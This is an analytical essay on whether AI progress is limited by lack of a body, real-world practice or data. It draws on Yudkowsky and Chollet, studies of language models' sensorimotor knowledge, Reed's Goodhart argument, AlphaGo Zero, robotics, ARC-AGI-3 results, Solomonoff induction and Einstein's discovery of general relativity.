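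Now suppose instead that the coin has some fixed chance of landing heads, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible beforehand. After M heads and N tails, the probability of heads on the next flip is

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession. It gives 1/2 before any flips, 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and 151/227, or about 0.67, after 150 heads and 75 tails. A predictor that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 does slightly better if that is the coin's true chance. But Laplace's rule predicts almost as well within a couple of hundred flips, and it also adapts to a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, which the fixed predictor can't do.

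People are even more general than Laplace's rule. If a sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, a person soon spots the pattern, while the rule only settles on a one-third chance of heads. Solomonoff induction, the theoretical method on which Hutter built AIXI, is more general than people. It considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones, but this takes more computation than any real machine can do. So in a world with regularities, some learners are more general than others, and the theorem does not imply that humans are the most general.

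Yudkowsky does grant Chollet a smaller point, which the theorem supports: even a very general learner needs some experience before it can handle a particular problem. But it may not need much. If an AI system took three days to learn to control an octopus's body, having to learn would hardly matter. Yudkowsky does not show that it would take three days rather than thirty years, and the time needed probably varies by skill.

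Yudkowsky responds similarly to the arguments about the body and upbringing. He argues that even if the brain's motor areas could never adapt to eight arms, people could learn to steer an octopus-shaped robot from a console, as they learn to fly aeroplanes. In his view, isolated children fail to develop normally because human brains evolved with other people present, so there was no selection for developing without them. An engineer might still be able to supply the same information in another way. His example is AlphaGo Zero, which in three days of playing against itself surpassed the skill at Go that humans had built up over centuries. However, a computer can practise Go without acting in the physical world.

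Yudkowsky thinks people with high IQs tell us little about machines, because human brains are all so alike. If a new mental ability needed ten genes and half the population carried each one, only about one person in a thousand (1 in 2¹⁰) would have all ten. Natural selection could hardly favour such a rare combination, so complex abilities end up either shared by nearly everyone or absent. Similarly, even the cleverest chimpanzee does not build rockets, but that did not show that no primate could.

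In response to the claim that brains are not the bottleneck, he imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster and can use computers but can't run new physics or biology experiments. He guesses that progress in AI might become 50 times faster. Giving today's researchers computers a thousand times faster would, he guesses, speed it up at most fivefold. He still concedes a good deal to Chollet, because the first guess implies that 95% of the extra thinking speed would be wasted. Both guesses also concern AI research, where most experiments run on computers, and a biologist who has to wait for mice would gain much less.

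Yudkowsky responds to the argument from civilisation that large groups of people think together inefficiently. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of opponents who chose their moves together online. An AI system with a fast connection to its own tools might lose less efficiency to coordination. Yudkowsky also does not accept that recursive improvement must be linear, since the world economy has grown exponentially despite its bottlenecks. The computer scientist Boaz Barak sympathises with parts of Chollet's essay but also disagrees with Chollet on this point. He thinks scientific progress has been accelerating because science produces better tools for science.

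The success of language models has since weakened the argument from civilisation in a way that neither of them spelled out. If most human intelligence is stored in books and programs, a machine can copy much of it by training on them. That training cannot give it tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people use but have not written down.

### Are brains too complex to model?

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur trained in several sciences, and the philosopher Barry Smith make a much stronger claim in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023). They hold that mathematics rules out human-level AI for good, and they do not expect machines to reach even the general intelligence of a crow.

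Landgrebe and Smith argue that the only way to build a machine as intelligent as a human is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software. They say an emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts how the system will behave, and that no one can build such a model of a complex system, which the brain and nervous system form. They conclude that human-level AI is impossible, and therefore superintelligence is too. They compare anyone who hopes for new mathematics to an inventor who hopes that new physics will permit a perpetual motion machine.

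They call a system complex when its behaviour depends on a long history, not just the last step or two, and when averaging over time or space loses essential information about it. Turbulent water is one of their simpler examples. Having many parts does not by itself make a system complex. They treat mind and body as one continuous system, so in their view a model of the brain alone would be incomplete.

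In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), the computer scientist William Rapaport objects that Landgrebe and Smith have shown only that current methods fall short. Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof of impossibility, and rely instead on the absence of a known method and on the opinions of eminent physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport adds that engineers have built working steam engines without an exact model of everything that happens inside them.

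Rapaport also rejects the premise that a machine must emulate the brain. Emulating a system means copying its internal steps, while simulating it means producing the same results by any method. For example, two programs can sort the same list in different ways. AI researchers mostly want the results, and the results don't have to be perfect, since people also act on partial and often mistaken models of the world. A self-driving car needs to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, but it doesn't need a mathematical proof that it will never have one. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who shows that no ladder can reach the Moon and forgets rockets.

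Landgrebe and Smith answer the appeal to approximate models by arguing that the errors in such a model of a complex system grow exponentially, so that it soon departs from reality. This is a serious problem for predicting what a particular person will say next week, but it matters much less for building an intelligent machine. A computer model of the weather can produce realistic storms long after it has diverged from the real weather, and a machine can likewise hold a sensible conversation without matching the one that any particular human would have had.

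Conversation is also where their position has fared worst. They wrote that no one could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any conversation. Chatbots trained on text now do so across a very wide range of subjects, though they still make mistakes, so the claim that complexity makes competent conversation impossible has failed. Rapaport himself doubted in 2023 that such systems understood what they wrote, and he expected AI to need other methods as well.

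### What text-trained models know about the senses

Language models offer a direct test of how far a learner can get without a body. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares four models' ratings of about 4,400 words with people's ratings on the same scales. The human ratings came from two surveys, of 829 and 3,500 people. The models, all from 2023, were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini.

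Seven of the 18 scales covered general properties of a word, such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete it is. Six measured how strongly people experience what the word refers to through a sense, such as touch or smell, and five covered movement of a part of the body, such as the hand or foot. When the models responded that they had no body, the researchers asked how strongly people experience each thing.

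For each model and scale, Xu and colleagues tested whether the model agreed with individual people less closely than two people agreed with each other. They then counted the cases in which they found no evidence that the model agreed less closely.

| Kind of scale | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Not about senses or movement | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

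The models did worse on the senses and worst on movement. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because people rarely describe their movements in words, or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. They note that damage to the brain's motor cortex impairs people's handling of action words, which supports the constitutive claim as an account of human thought.

GPT-4's results make the gap look less fundamental, because the model had learned a great deal about what people feel without feeling anything itself. Its average ratings of how much people use their hands with the thing a word names had a correlation of 0.66 with the human averages, where 1 would mean that both ranked the words in the same order and 0 that the rankings were unrelated. For touch, the correlation was 0.76. On touch, vision and hand movement, GPT-4 agreed with individual people more closely than they agreed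 with each other. But a model that predicts the average opinion will often match a person better than another person with unusual opinions does, so this result doesn't mean that GPT-4 knew more about touch than people did.

The effect of training on images is less clear. GPT-4, which was trained on images as well as text, improved most over GPT-3.5 on scales connected with vision. How strongly a scale was connected with vision explained 70% of the variation in improvement across scales. When Gemini, which was also trained on video, was compared with PaLM 2, the figure was 26%, and Gemini still did not match human agreement on any of the sensory scales. The models in each pair differed in many ways besides training on images, and the companies kept most of the details secret. DeepSeek-V3, a later model trained on text, performed about as well as GPT-4.

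Other studies found no benefit from images. In *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025), models that could process pictures agreed with people about the visual aspects of words no better than models that could not. Xu and colleagues hope that sensor data and robots will help, and cite RT-2, a model that links images and language to a robot's actions. None of these comparisons included a model trained on a robot's movements, so they do not show whether such training would close the gap in the motor ratings.

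### Learning about bodies at second hand

In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) closed much of the gap without a robot by further training GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on human ratings of about 2,400 words. Before this training, the model's ratings matched people's poorly, with a correlation of 0.51 on its best scale, use of the hand, and slightly below zero on vision, although the model can process images.

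The researchers tested the model on a separate set of 1,572 words. They measured which words it treated as similar in bodily experience and compared the result with people's ratings. Agreement rose from 0.192 to 0.724 after training. A version trained on Dutch ratings reached 0.577 on English words, so it had not simply memorised the answers. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet agreement on movement also rose, from 0.105 to 0.345. But the improvement depended on the form of training. A version that learned from questions and answers did no better than the original on five of the 11 scales.

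The ratings depended on the bodily experience of the people who gave them, but the model needed none of its own. It learned from people's reports, much as people blind from birth learn about colours and come to use colour concepts in a similar way to the sighted. This counts against the developmental claim, at least for knowledge that people can put into words or numbers.

A harder test is whether models use such knowledge without being asked for it. Chlapanis and colleagues asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". They sorted the answers into categories such as bodily experience, emotion, social life and verbal association, then checked whether models and people drew on the same categories for the same words. The best model's correlation with people was 0.38, while the researchers estimated that the correlation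 between two groups of people would be 0.97. The words came from a German study, and translation may have widened the gap, but a second experiment with different words and categories found a similar one, with correlations of 0.37 and 0.92.

In free listing, the models produced too many verbal associations and too few emotions and inner states. Larger models did no better, and adding images did not eliminate the difference. But when asked to rate how strongly words related to things like colour, emotion and movement, the best model scored 0.76, compared with an estimated 0.87 for people. On words used in both tasks, models reached 78% of the human level in rating but only 32% in free listing. They contained much of the knowledge but did not use it as people do. The lack of a body may not be the whole reason, because models without the later training that turns them into assistants were moderately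 closer to people.

All these tests measure how closely a model resembles people, not how well it can think. GPT-5.4 scored only 0.30 in the main listing experiment, yet it is far more capable than GPT-3.5. Systems of the same general kind have also produced the proofs that Genewein and colleagues list, regardless of what they associate with "justice". The constitutive claim may well be true of human concepts, but the evidence is against it as a limit on machine intelligence, since models without bodies now do work that people used to count as thinking. A defender can reply that this is not real thinking, but then the claim no longer limits what machines can do.

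The results support the informational claim. Models are least accurate about movement, which people seldom describe, and they improve when given the missing reports. Learning from text alone is also extremely inefficient. According to Xu and colleagues, a person would need about 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text. A body might supply some of the same knowledge far more efficiently, along with skills that ratings can't test. A model can give "shouter" a high score for use of the mouth, as people do, without being able to shout.

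## Do real-world skills have to be practised in the real world?

Learning a skill usually takes practice as well as second-hand knowledge, and the learner needs some way to tell whether each attempt worked. If AI systems can get that practice only by acting in the real world, their abilities will improve no faster than feedback arrives from those actions.

### Reed's argument

Many people in the AI industry expect AI systems to take over AI research and then improve quickly at everything else, mostly inside data centres. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that this will not happen quickly, because nobody gets good at solving problems without real problems to practise on.

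Reed first claims that AI systems become good at what they have practised. That would explain why their abilities are so uneven, with some models outscoring law graduates on the bar exam but still losing at tic-tac-toe. He also cites the training work at Mechanize, a firm that builds practice tasks for AI models. An engineer there spends about a week on each task, which is meant to fix a single failure seen in a leading model. Reed reasons that if skills carried over well from one task to another, nobody would need to fix these failures one at a time.

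Reed adds that most tasks have no record to practise on. Programming is an exception because its vast archive of code is the work itself. For closing an investment deal or negotiating with an armed group, the internet has advice and commentary but no step-by-step record of people doing it. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Better sample efficiency would not help, because even a learner that needs only a thousandth of the data cannot learn without any.

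Reed doubts that simulated practice could replace practice in the real world. A simulated test only stands in for the real task, and Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. On SWE-bench, a test made of programming tasks from real projects, the projects' maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. An isolated AI system could therefore keep raising its scores without getting much better at the job. More tentatively, Reed adds that some practice data cannot be simulated at all, because they depend on what real customers, voters or opponents want, and the simulator lacks that information.

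He concludes that AI cannot gain broad ability until companies deploy it throughout the economy. He makes an exception for programming, where AI companies are their own customers, and he does not think superintelligence is impossible. He also acknowledges that a company could build its own factories and pay the workers to wear cameras and motion sensors, though that would be slow and expensive.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about simulation, because a learner with a good enough simulator could produce its own records to replace the missing ones.

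### What Reed takes from Hayek

Reed calls his point about preferences "Hayekian", after the economist Friedrich Hayek, though he is not sure he fully understands it. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that central planners cannot run an economy well because no single mind can hold the knowledge they would need. Much of this knowledge concerns particular times and places. A shipper, for example, may earn a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty. Prices let people act on such knowledge without sharing it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without knowing why.

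In 1945 Hayek was mainly describing knowledge that somebody already has. His 1968 lecture *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* comes closer to Reed's claim, because it treats competition as a way to discover facts that would otherwise stay unknown. If ten companies each release a new phone, nobody knows which one buyers will prefer until the phones are on sale. Before then, a simulator cannot copy the answer from any record, because the buyers have not chosen yet.

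But lacking a fact is different from lacking a skill. Even an experienced negotiator does not know a stranger's lowest price in advance, and much of the skill lies in finding it out. Hayek's argument implies that a superintelligence would also have to ask, watch or trade to learn such things, but it could still be good at asking.

The argument also has less force in science. Hayek distinguished the temporary circumstances that markets reveal from the general facts that scientists look for, and he granted that a well-chosen group of experts might be best placed to command scientific knowledge. Reed doubts, for example, that an isolated data centre could cure Alzheimer's disease. Finding a cure may well require experiments, but not to discover anyone's preferences.

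### How AlphaGo Zero practised alone

AlphaGo Zero, which Yudkowsky used as an example of fast learning, taught itself Go without any records of human play. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the method in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. A neural network takes the board position as input and produces a probability p for each possible move and an estimate v, from −1 to 1, of whether the player will win. Before each move, the program uses the network to explore 1,600 lines of play, which takes about 0.4 seconds. This search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess.

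After each game the program knows who won, so it can compare the network's guesses with something better. Training adjusts the network to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²,

where z is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, π is the probability that the search gave each move, and θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner and the second penalises disagreement with the search. The last term keeps the numbers in the network small, which discourages it from memorising particular games. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to imitate, and so on.

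AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. Played one at a time, at an hour each, those games would have taken about 560 years. It then won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. So a program can learn a skill without any record of people using it, and in Go, self-play worked better than learning from human games.

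Go suits this kind of practice unusually well. The program contained the complete rules, so it could calculate the exact position each move would produce and score a finished game without a human judge. Neither player has hidden information. Losing does no damage, and a new game can start at once. Because the program played itself, its opponent was always equally strong. Silver and colleagues say their approach applies most directly to games of this kind, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, but they note that similar methods have worked in video games, robotics and industrial control.

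A sales negotiation meets few of these conditions. A program has no rule for determining whether a particular customer would have accepted an offer. Two copies of a model could bargain with each other a million times and mainly get better at bargaining with copies of themselves, rather than with customers.

### Robots between simulation and reality

Robots are a good test of Reed's argument, because their tasks fall somewhere between Go and a sales negotiation. Physicists know the laws of motion, so a computer can simulate a robot and let it practise thousands of times in parallel, without anyone having to reset the task after each attempt. But the simulation is approximate, so skills learned in it may fail on a real machine.

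Friction shows how this happens. An object that a robot pushes across a table and releases at speed v slides a distance of

d = v² / (2μg),

where g is the strength of gravity and μ measures the friction between the object and the table. At one metre a second, a mug slides about 10 centimetres if μ is 0.5 and about 17 centimetres if μ is 0.3. A robot that practised only with the first value would push the mug too far on a smoother table. Simulators make similar errors about soft materials, delays in the motors and the way light falls on a camera.

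Engineers can measure the real robot and correct the simulator to match. They can also randomly vary the simulated friction, weights and delays during training, so that they don't have to guess the exact values. A robot that has practised pushing a mug across many simulated tables does best if it watches how far the mug slides and adjusts its next push.

In 2019 OpenAI used this kind of training to teach a robot hand to handle a Rubik's Cube. An ordinary algorithm worked out which faces to turn, and the hand had to learn how to turn them. It practised only in simulation, for the equivalent of roughly 13,000 years. The real hand then solved 60% of scrambles that needed 15 turns, but only 20% of the hardest ones, which needed 26. It also kept working when researchers put a rubber glove on it, although its training had not included one. The simulated practice therefore carried over to the real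 world, but an enormous amount of it produced a rather unreliable skill.

The company Physical Intelligence relied more on real practice. In 2025 it trained a model on recordings from robots in about 100 locations, plus data from other robots and the web. In homes that were not in its training data, the model did chores such as clearing away dishes about as well as a model trained in those homes, though it still made mistakes. The robots needed real experience, as Reed would expect, but not in every home, because much of what they learned in one kitchen also worked in others.

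The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that the main obstacle in robotics is the learning method rather than the machines or the data. With very little training, people can do useful work with today's robots by remote control, so the hardware must already be good enough for that work. He thinks that if AI systems learned as people do, robotics would largely be solved, and companies would not have to send robots into a thousand homes to learn to fold laundry.

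When a person can do a task by controlling a robot remotely, that is good evidence that the robot's hardware is adequate, but weaker evidence about how much data a machine would need to learn the task. The operator may need little training because they have spent decades handling objects. Still, they did so with hands rather than metal grippers, so much of that practice must carry over to a very different body.

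The Shanghai AI Laboratory's survey *Physical AI* (2026) still describes AI that can handle a wide range of physical tasks as a goal, with narrow automation as the starting point. It emphasises reliability and the transfer of skills from simulation to real machines.

### Unfamiliar worlds made of software

A robot has to learn something new while also coping with friction, noise and breakages. ARC-AGI-3, designed by François Chollet and colleagues at the ARC Prize Foundation, tests the learning without the physical problems. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. A player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover both by trying things. Ten members of the public attempted each game, and the designers considered only games that at least two people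 could finish on their first encounter.

The score depends on how few actions a player needs. For each level,

level score = (h / a)²,

where a is the number of actions the AI system took and h is the number taken by a fairly efficient human, with a cap for results slightly better than human. A system that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a system that matched the human on the first level and then got stuck would score 6.7%.

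In March 2026, the best model on ARC-AGI-3, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, and leading models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.1% and 0.4%. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it scored 99.9% when OpenAI adapted the harness, the software that surrounds a model and passes information to and from it. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with an adapted harness in November. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to an ARC Prize figure that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month. A system would get 70.3% if it finished every level but used about 19% more actions than the human on each one.

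A harness can greatly change a model's score. In the foundation's early tests, one built by outside researchers raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. The foundation therefore warned against treating scores from specially built harnesses as progress towards general intelligence. Standard scores may not be strictly comparable over time either. In March, a model's whole reply carried over to its next turn, while the setup ARC Prize described in September let a model choose which notes to keep.

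Practice on similar games may also have helped. The foundation believes that leading models had trained, deliberately or not, on many puzzles like those in its two earlier tests. One Google model used the correct colour code for those puzzles without being told it. The games that decide the ARC-AGI-3 scores are private and differ from the published ones, so such preparation is harder but still possible.

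With those reservations, the results are a serious problem for the view that AI systems can do only what they have practised. GPT-6.2 Astra learned the rules and goals of unfamiliar games from not many more actions than people need. This matters most where each action takes a lot of time or money, as it does for a robot or a company. Learning the games by brute force would have been much less impressive. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes an early trial of the test in which a program could take up to 96,000 steps per game within an eight-hour run of three games. A robot taking one step a minute would need 67 days to take that many.

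The results also weaken Reed's reply to the suggestion that researchers could build an AI system that learns quickly once it leaves the data centre. He says they could not tell which learning method was best without a varied set of real problems. ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a system learns on a varied set of problems that exist only in software. It would give researchers some evidence about which methods learn best, though a method that does well on it might still do badly in a hospital or a factory.

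Those games are much easier to learn from than a hospital or a factory, though. Nothing changes until the player acts, so a model has unlimited time to think, and the score does not count its reasoning or its use of other software. The designers chose rules that people can work out in about 20 minutes, and the computer can check with certainty whether a player has won. A nurse or a factory manager often has to act before the situation is clear and may never find out whether another choice would have been better. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) called the model impressive but expected it to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

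### Learning on the job

Reed borrowed part of his argument from Patel, who thinks AI systems will need to keep learning while they work. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) compares how the models of the time learned to a strange way of teaching the saxophone. One student tries to play, makes a mistake and leaves. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes before trying. However good the notes become, no student will play well, because nobody gets to practise. A model that starts each session with the same fixed network and some written instructions is in a similar position.

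ARC-AGI-3 suggests that notes can be more useful than this comparison implies, at least for some tasks. According to posts by ARC Prize that Marcus reproduced, GPT-6 Astra kept a compact record during one game of the current level, the positions and lengths of the moving parts, and what each control did. This works because a few lines of text can capture the rules of such a game, though not tacit knowledge such as how to hold one's lips on a saxophone. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel (2026) still holds that AI systems will not do whole jobs as well as people until experience changes the model itself.

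Many jobs lie between the game and the saxophone. A biologist told Patel that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel answered that it would not be worth training a model for each small task that a person just picks up, because every job contains hundreds of them and every laboratory prepares its slides differently.

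If AI systems could do the same, Patel thinks the result might be a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". Copies of one model would work in many different jobs, and their developer would combine what they learned into a single system, which would in effect learn every job at once. Patel thinks such a system could quickly become a superintelligence without further improvements to its algorithms. Reed cites deployment as a reason to expect delay, but Patel thinks it could drive very rapid progress.

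The length of the wait would then depend on the job. If 10,000 copies worked as consultants for a month, together they would gather more than 800 years of experience, but not all of it would be useful because many copies would see much the same things. Patel expects the first thousand consultants to learn a great deal and the next thousand less, and he doubts that the millionth would see much that the others had missed. He also expects the ability to learn on the job to arrive gradually, and in December 2025 he thought it might take another five to ten years to reach human level.

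More copies of an AI help least where feedback is slow. A salesperson learns within minutes whether a customer will buy, so a thousand copies could try a thousand approaches in an afternoon. A manager who opens a factory may wait years to learn whether it was a good idea. A thousand copies could open a thousand factories, at enormous cost, but they would have to wait just as long to learn which ones succeeded.

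## How much can be learned from data that already exist?

While a slow experiment runs, a reasoner can reanalyze data from earlier ones. If those data hold far more than people have noticed, a better thinker could learn a great deal without waiting for new results.

### An alien message

Yudkowsky argued for this possibility through a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story, stars brighten and dim one at a time, about once a second, spelling out a binary message to Earth. The message stops after a month and a half, at 4,194,304 bits, which form a picture of 512 by 256 cells. The people of this Earth have an average IQ of 140 and get ten years to study the picture before a second one arrives.

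Two theories remain after those ten years: that the picture shows objects in a five-dimensional space, or that it shows a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change according to simple rules. The second picture fits the five-dimensional theory and none of the leading cellular automaton theories, and it lets physicists guess at laws of motion. The third shows how the objects accelerate, and physicists have to make a major revision. The fifth looks almost exactly as everyone expects, and millennia later the aliens are still trying to teach humanity their sign for "rock".

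Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might rank Newton's theory higher. He adds that one frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

He accepts that there are limits. One more bit of data cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and a bit unrelated to a quantity gives no information about it. He complains that people hear "there is a limit" and assume the limit must be near.

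Progress in his story still depends heavily on new data. After ten years of brilliant thought, the characters could not decide between the two theories until they received the first 128 bits of the second picture.

### Solomonoff induction

Yudkowsky's theoretical limit is Solomonoff induction, the program-weighing method behind AIXI. Before any data arrive, a program L bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so a 10-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. The method then discards every program whose output disagrees with the data. For data x, the remaining weight is

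M(x) = Σ 2⁻ᴸ⁽ᵖ⁾,

where the sum covers every program p whose output begins with x, and L(p) is its length. The method predicts the next bit by comparing the weight of the programs that print a 1 next with the weight of those that print a 0.

Suppose a program of K bits prints the real data exactly. The rules for writing programs keep the total weight at 1 or less, so this program starts with a share of at least 2⁻ᴷ. Each time the method gives the actual next bit a probability below one half, that bit rules out programs with more than half the remaining weight, and the correct program's share more than doubles. A share cannot exceed 1, so the method makes at most K such mistakes, however long the data continue.

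The method therefore supports Yudkowsky's claim in principle. If a law of physics fits into 1,000 characters of code at eight bits each, K is 8,000. A single uncompressed 640-by-480 webcam frame, at 24 bits per pixel, contains about 7.4 million bits.

But to print the frames, the program must specify the apple, the lighting, the camera and the random noise in each pixel as well as the law, and these may together take far more code than the law does. A crude rule such as "the red patch moves down faster and faster" could print three frames from a shorter program than one that contains general relativity, the Earth and a camera. The limit on mistakes guarantees good predictions in the long run, but after three frames the leading program might not contain the law in a form that a physicist would recognise.

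The weights also depend on the programming language. Switching languages changes the length of the shortest program for any data by at most a fixed number of bits. That difference hardly matters after a large amount of varied data, but after three frames it could determine which theory gets the most weight.

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly. Some programs run for a very long time before they print anything, others run forever, and Turing proved that no general method can tell them apart. A time limit on each program would solve that problem, but there would still be far too many programs to try. There are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 300 bits, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A real reasoner has to use shortcuts to find promising hypotheses, and it may never think of the right one even when the data would support it. Yudkowsky himself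 would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no superintelligence will come close to using its data with full efficiency.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Three frames are the fewest that can show acceleration. If the apple is at heights x₁, x₂ and x₃ in frames separated by a time t, its acceleration is

a = (x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁) / t².

At 30 frames a second, the apple falls about 1.1 centimetres further between the second and third frames than between the first and second, a difference that a webcam close to the apple could detect. But any three heights fit some constant acceleration, so testing whether the acceleration is constant would require a fourth frame.

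The computational physicist who writes as titotal argues that no amount of intelligence could get from these frames to Newton's law of gravity, let alone to Einstein's theory. Under Newton's law, all masses attract each other with a force proportional to 1/r², where r is the distance between them. The frames show only that something moves downward. The cause could be the ground pushing or pulling on everything equally, an unseen property of objects like electric charge, or the camera being on an accelerating spaceship. To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the reasoner would have to suppose that an object roughly 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple lies out of view.

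A second apple would not help. By Newton's law, two apples of 0.1 kilograms each, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of

6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

If only their gravitational attraction acted on them, the two apples would each move about 1.3 billionths of a metre in ten seconds, roughly a three-hundredth of the shortest wavelength of visible light. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because it omits a division by the apple's mass.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, more than seven billion times the force of that attraction. Averaging over many videos would reduce random errors, but it would not remove the regular effect each apple has on the airflow around the other. In 1798 Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls with a special balance shielded from draughts.

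The frames also could not show that gravity follows an inverse-square law. Over a fall of one metre towards the Earth, an inverse-square law strengthens the pull by about 3 parts in 10 million, and an inverse-cube law would strengthen it by about 5. A webcam is far too imprecise to detect the difference.

General relativity makes it even harder to rule out that the apple was filmed in an accelerating spaceship. Einstein built the theory on the principle that objects fall the same way in a small room resting on the Earth as in one accelerating through empty space. If he was right, no one could tell from a short video of one apple's fall which of the two rooms it was filmed in.

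A defender of Yudkowsky could use the light in the images as evidence instead of the falling object's motion, since shadows, colours and reflections all depend on physics. But a webcam records only three broad bands of colour, which blur the fine detail that helped physicists discover quantum theory. And the pictures that titotal invited readers to study were computer graphics, made with software that contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

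These arguments work against the claim that a few frames could single out the right theory. They do not refute Yudkowsky's milder claim that general relativity would be one hypothesis among others. As titotal points out, though, the knowledge matters only if someone could use it to achieve something, and a long list of theories that includes the right one is of little use until further observations shorten it. But titotal also grants that an AI system with all the evidence physicists have collected could work out their laws much faster than they did.

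### Einstein and the eclipse

Einstein's discovery of general relativity is a fairer test, because he had centuries of data. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) describes what physicists knew before 1915. The Michelson–Morley experiment had found that the speed of light does not change with the Earth's motion, which fitted his 1905 special theory of relativity. Newton had used pendulums to confirm that gravity accelerates all bodies equally, to one part in a thousand, and Loránd Eötvös later confirmed it to one part in a billion.

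Newton's theory of gravity had one known failure. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds (0.012 degrees) more per century than the theory predicts. Most astronomers were not worried, because an undiscovered planet, which they called Vulcan, could explain the difference. This was a sensible guess, since the same kind of reasoning about the orbit of Uranus had led astronomers to Neptune in 1846. Reasoning from existing data suggested an undiscovered planet in both cases, but Vulcan does not exist.

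Einstein's theory of gravity started from his realisation in 1907 that a person falling freely from a roof would feel no gravity, not from Mercury's orbit. He spent eight years turning that idea into a theory. According to *LLMs can't jump*, he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations in 1913 but rejected them because they wrongly believed that the equations would not give Newton's law where gravity is weak. Einstein then spent two years on an inferior set before he completed the theory in November 1915. He was not waiting for any experiment during those two years, so a faster or more careful thinker would have saved most of them.

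That month he also calculated what the new theory implied for Mercury. On each orbit, the planet's closest point to the Sun should advance by an extra

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)) radians,

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a half the length of the orbit, and e a measure of how stretched the orbit is. The result is 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ radians. Mercury completes 415 orbits a century, and the total comes to 43 arcseconds. Astronomers had measured every quantity in the formula already, so Einstein had no number to adjust.

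In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that the match between Einstein's theory and Mercury's known orbit was enough to establish the theory. It says scientists prefer predictions of new data mainly to guard against hindsight and cheating, a protection that a careful reasoner would not need. To see how strong old evidence can be, suppose that a hidden planet was equally likely to produce any advance between 0 and 100 arcseconds. It would have had a 2% chance of producing one within an arcsecond of 43, whereas Einstein's theory allowed no value outside that range. The match would then multiply the odds in favour of the theory over the planet by about 50. It would count for less if Einstein had tried dozens of theories until one fitted. He did drop his 1913 version partly because it failed on Mercury, but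 he had tried only a few.

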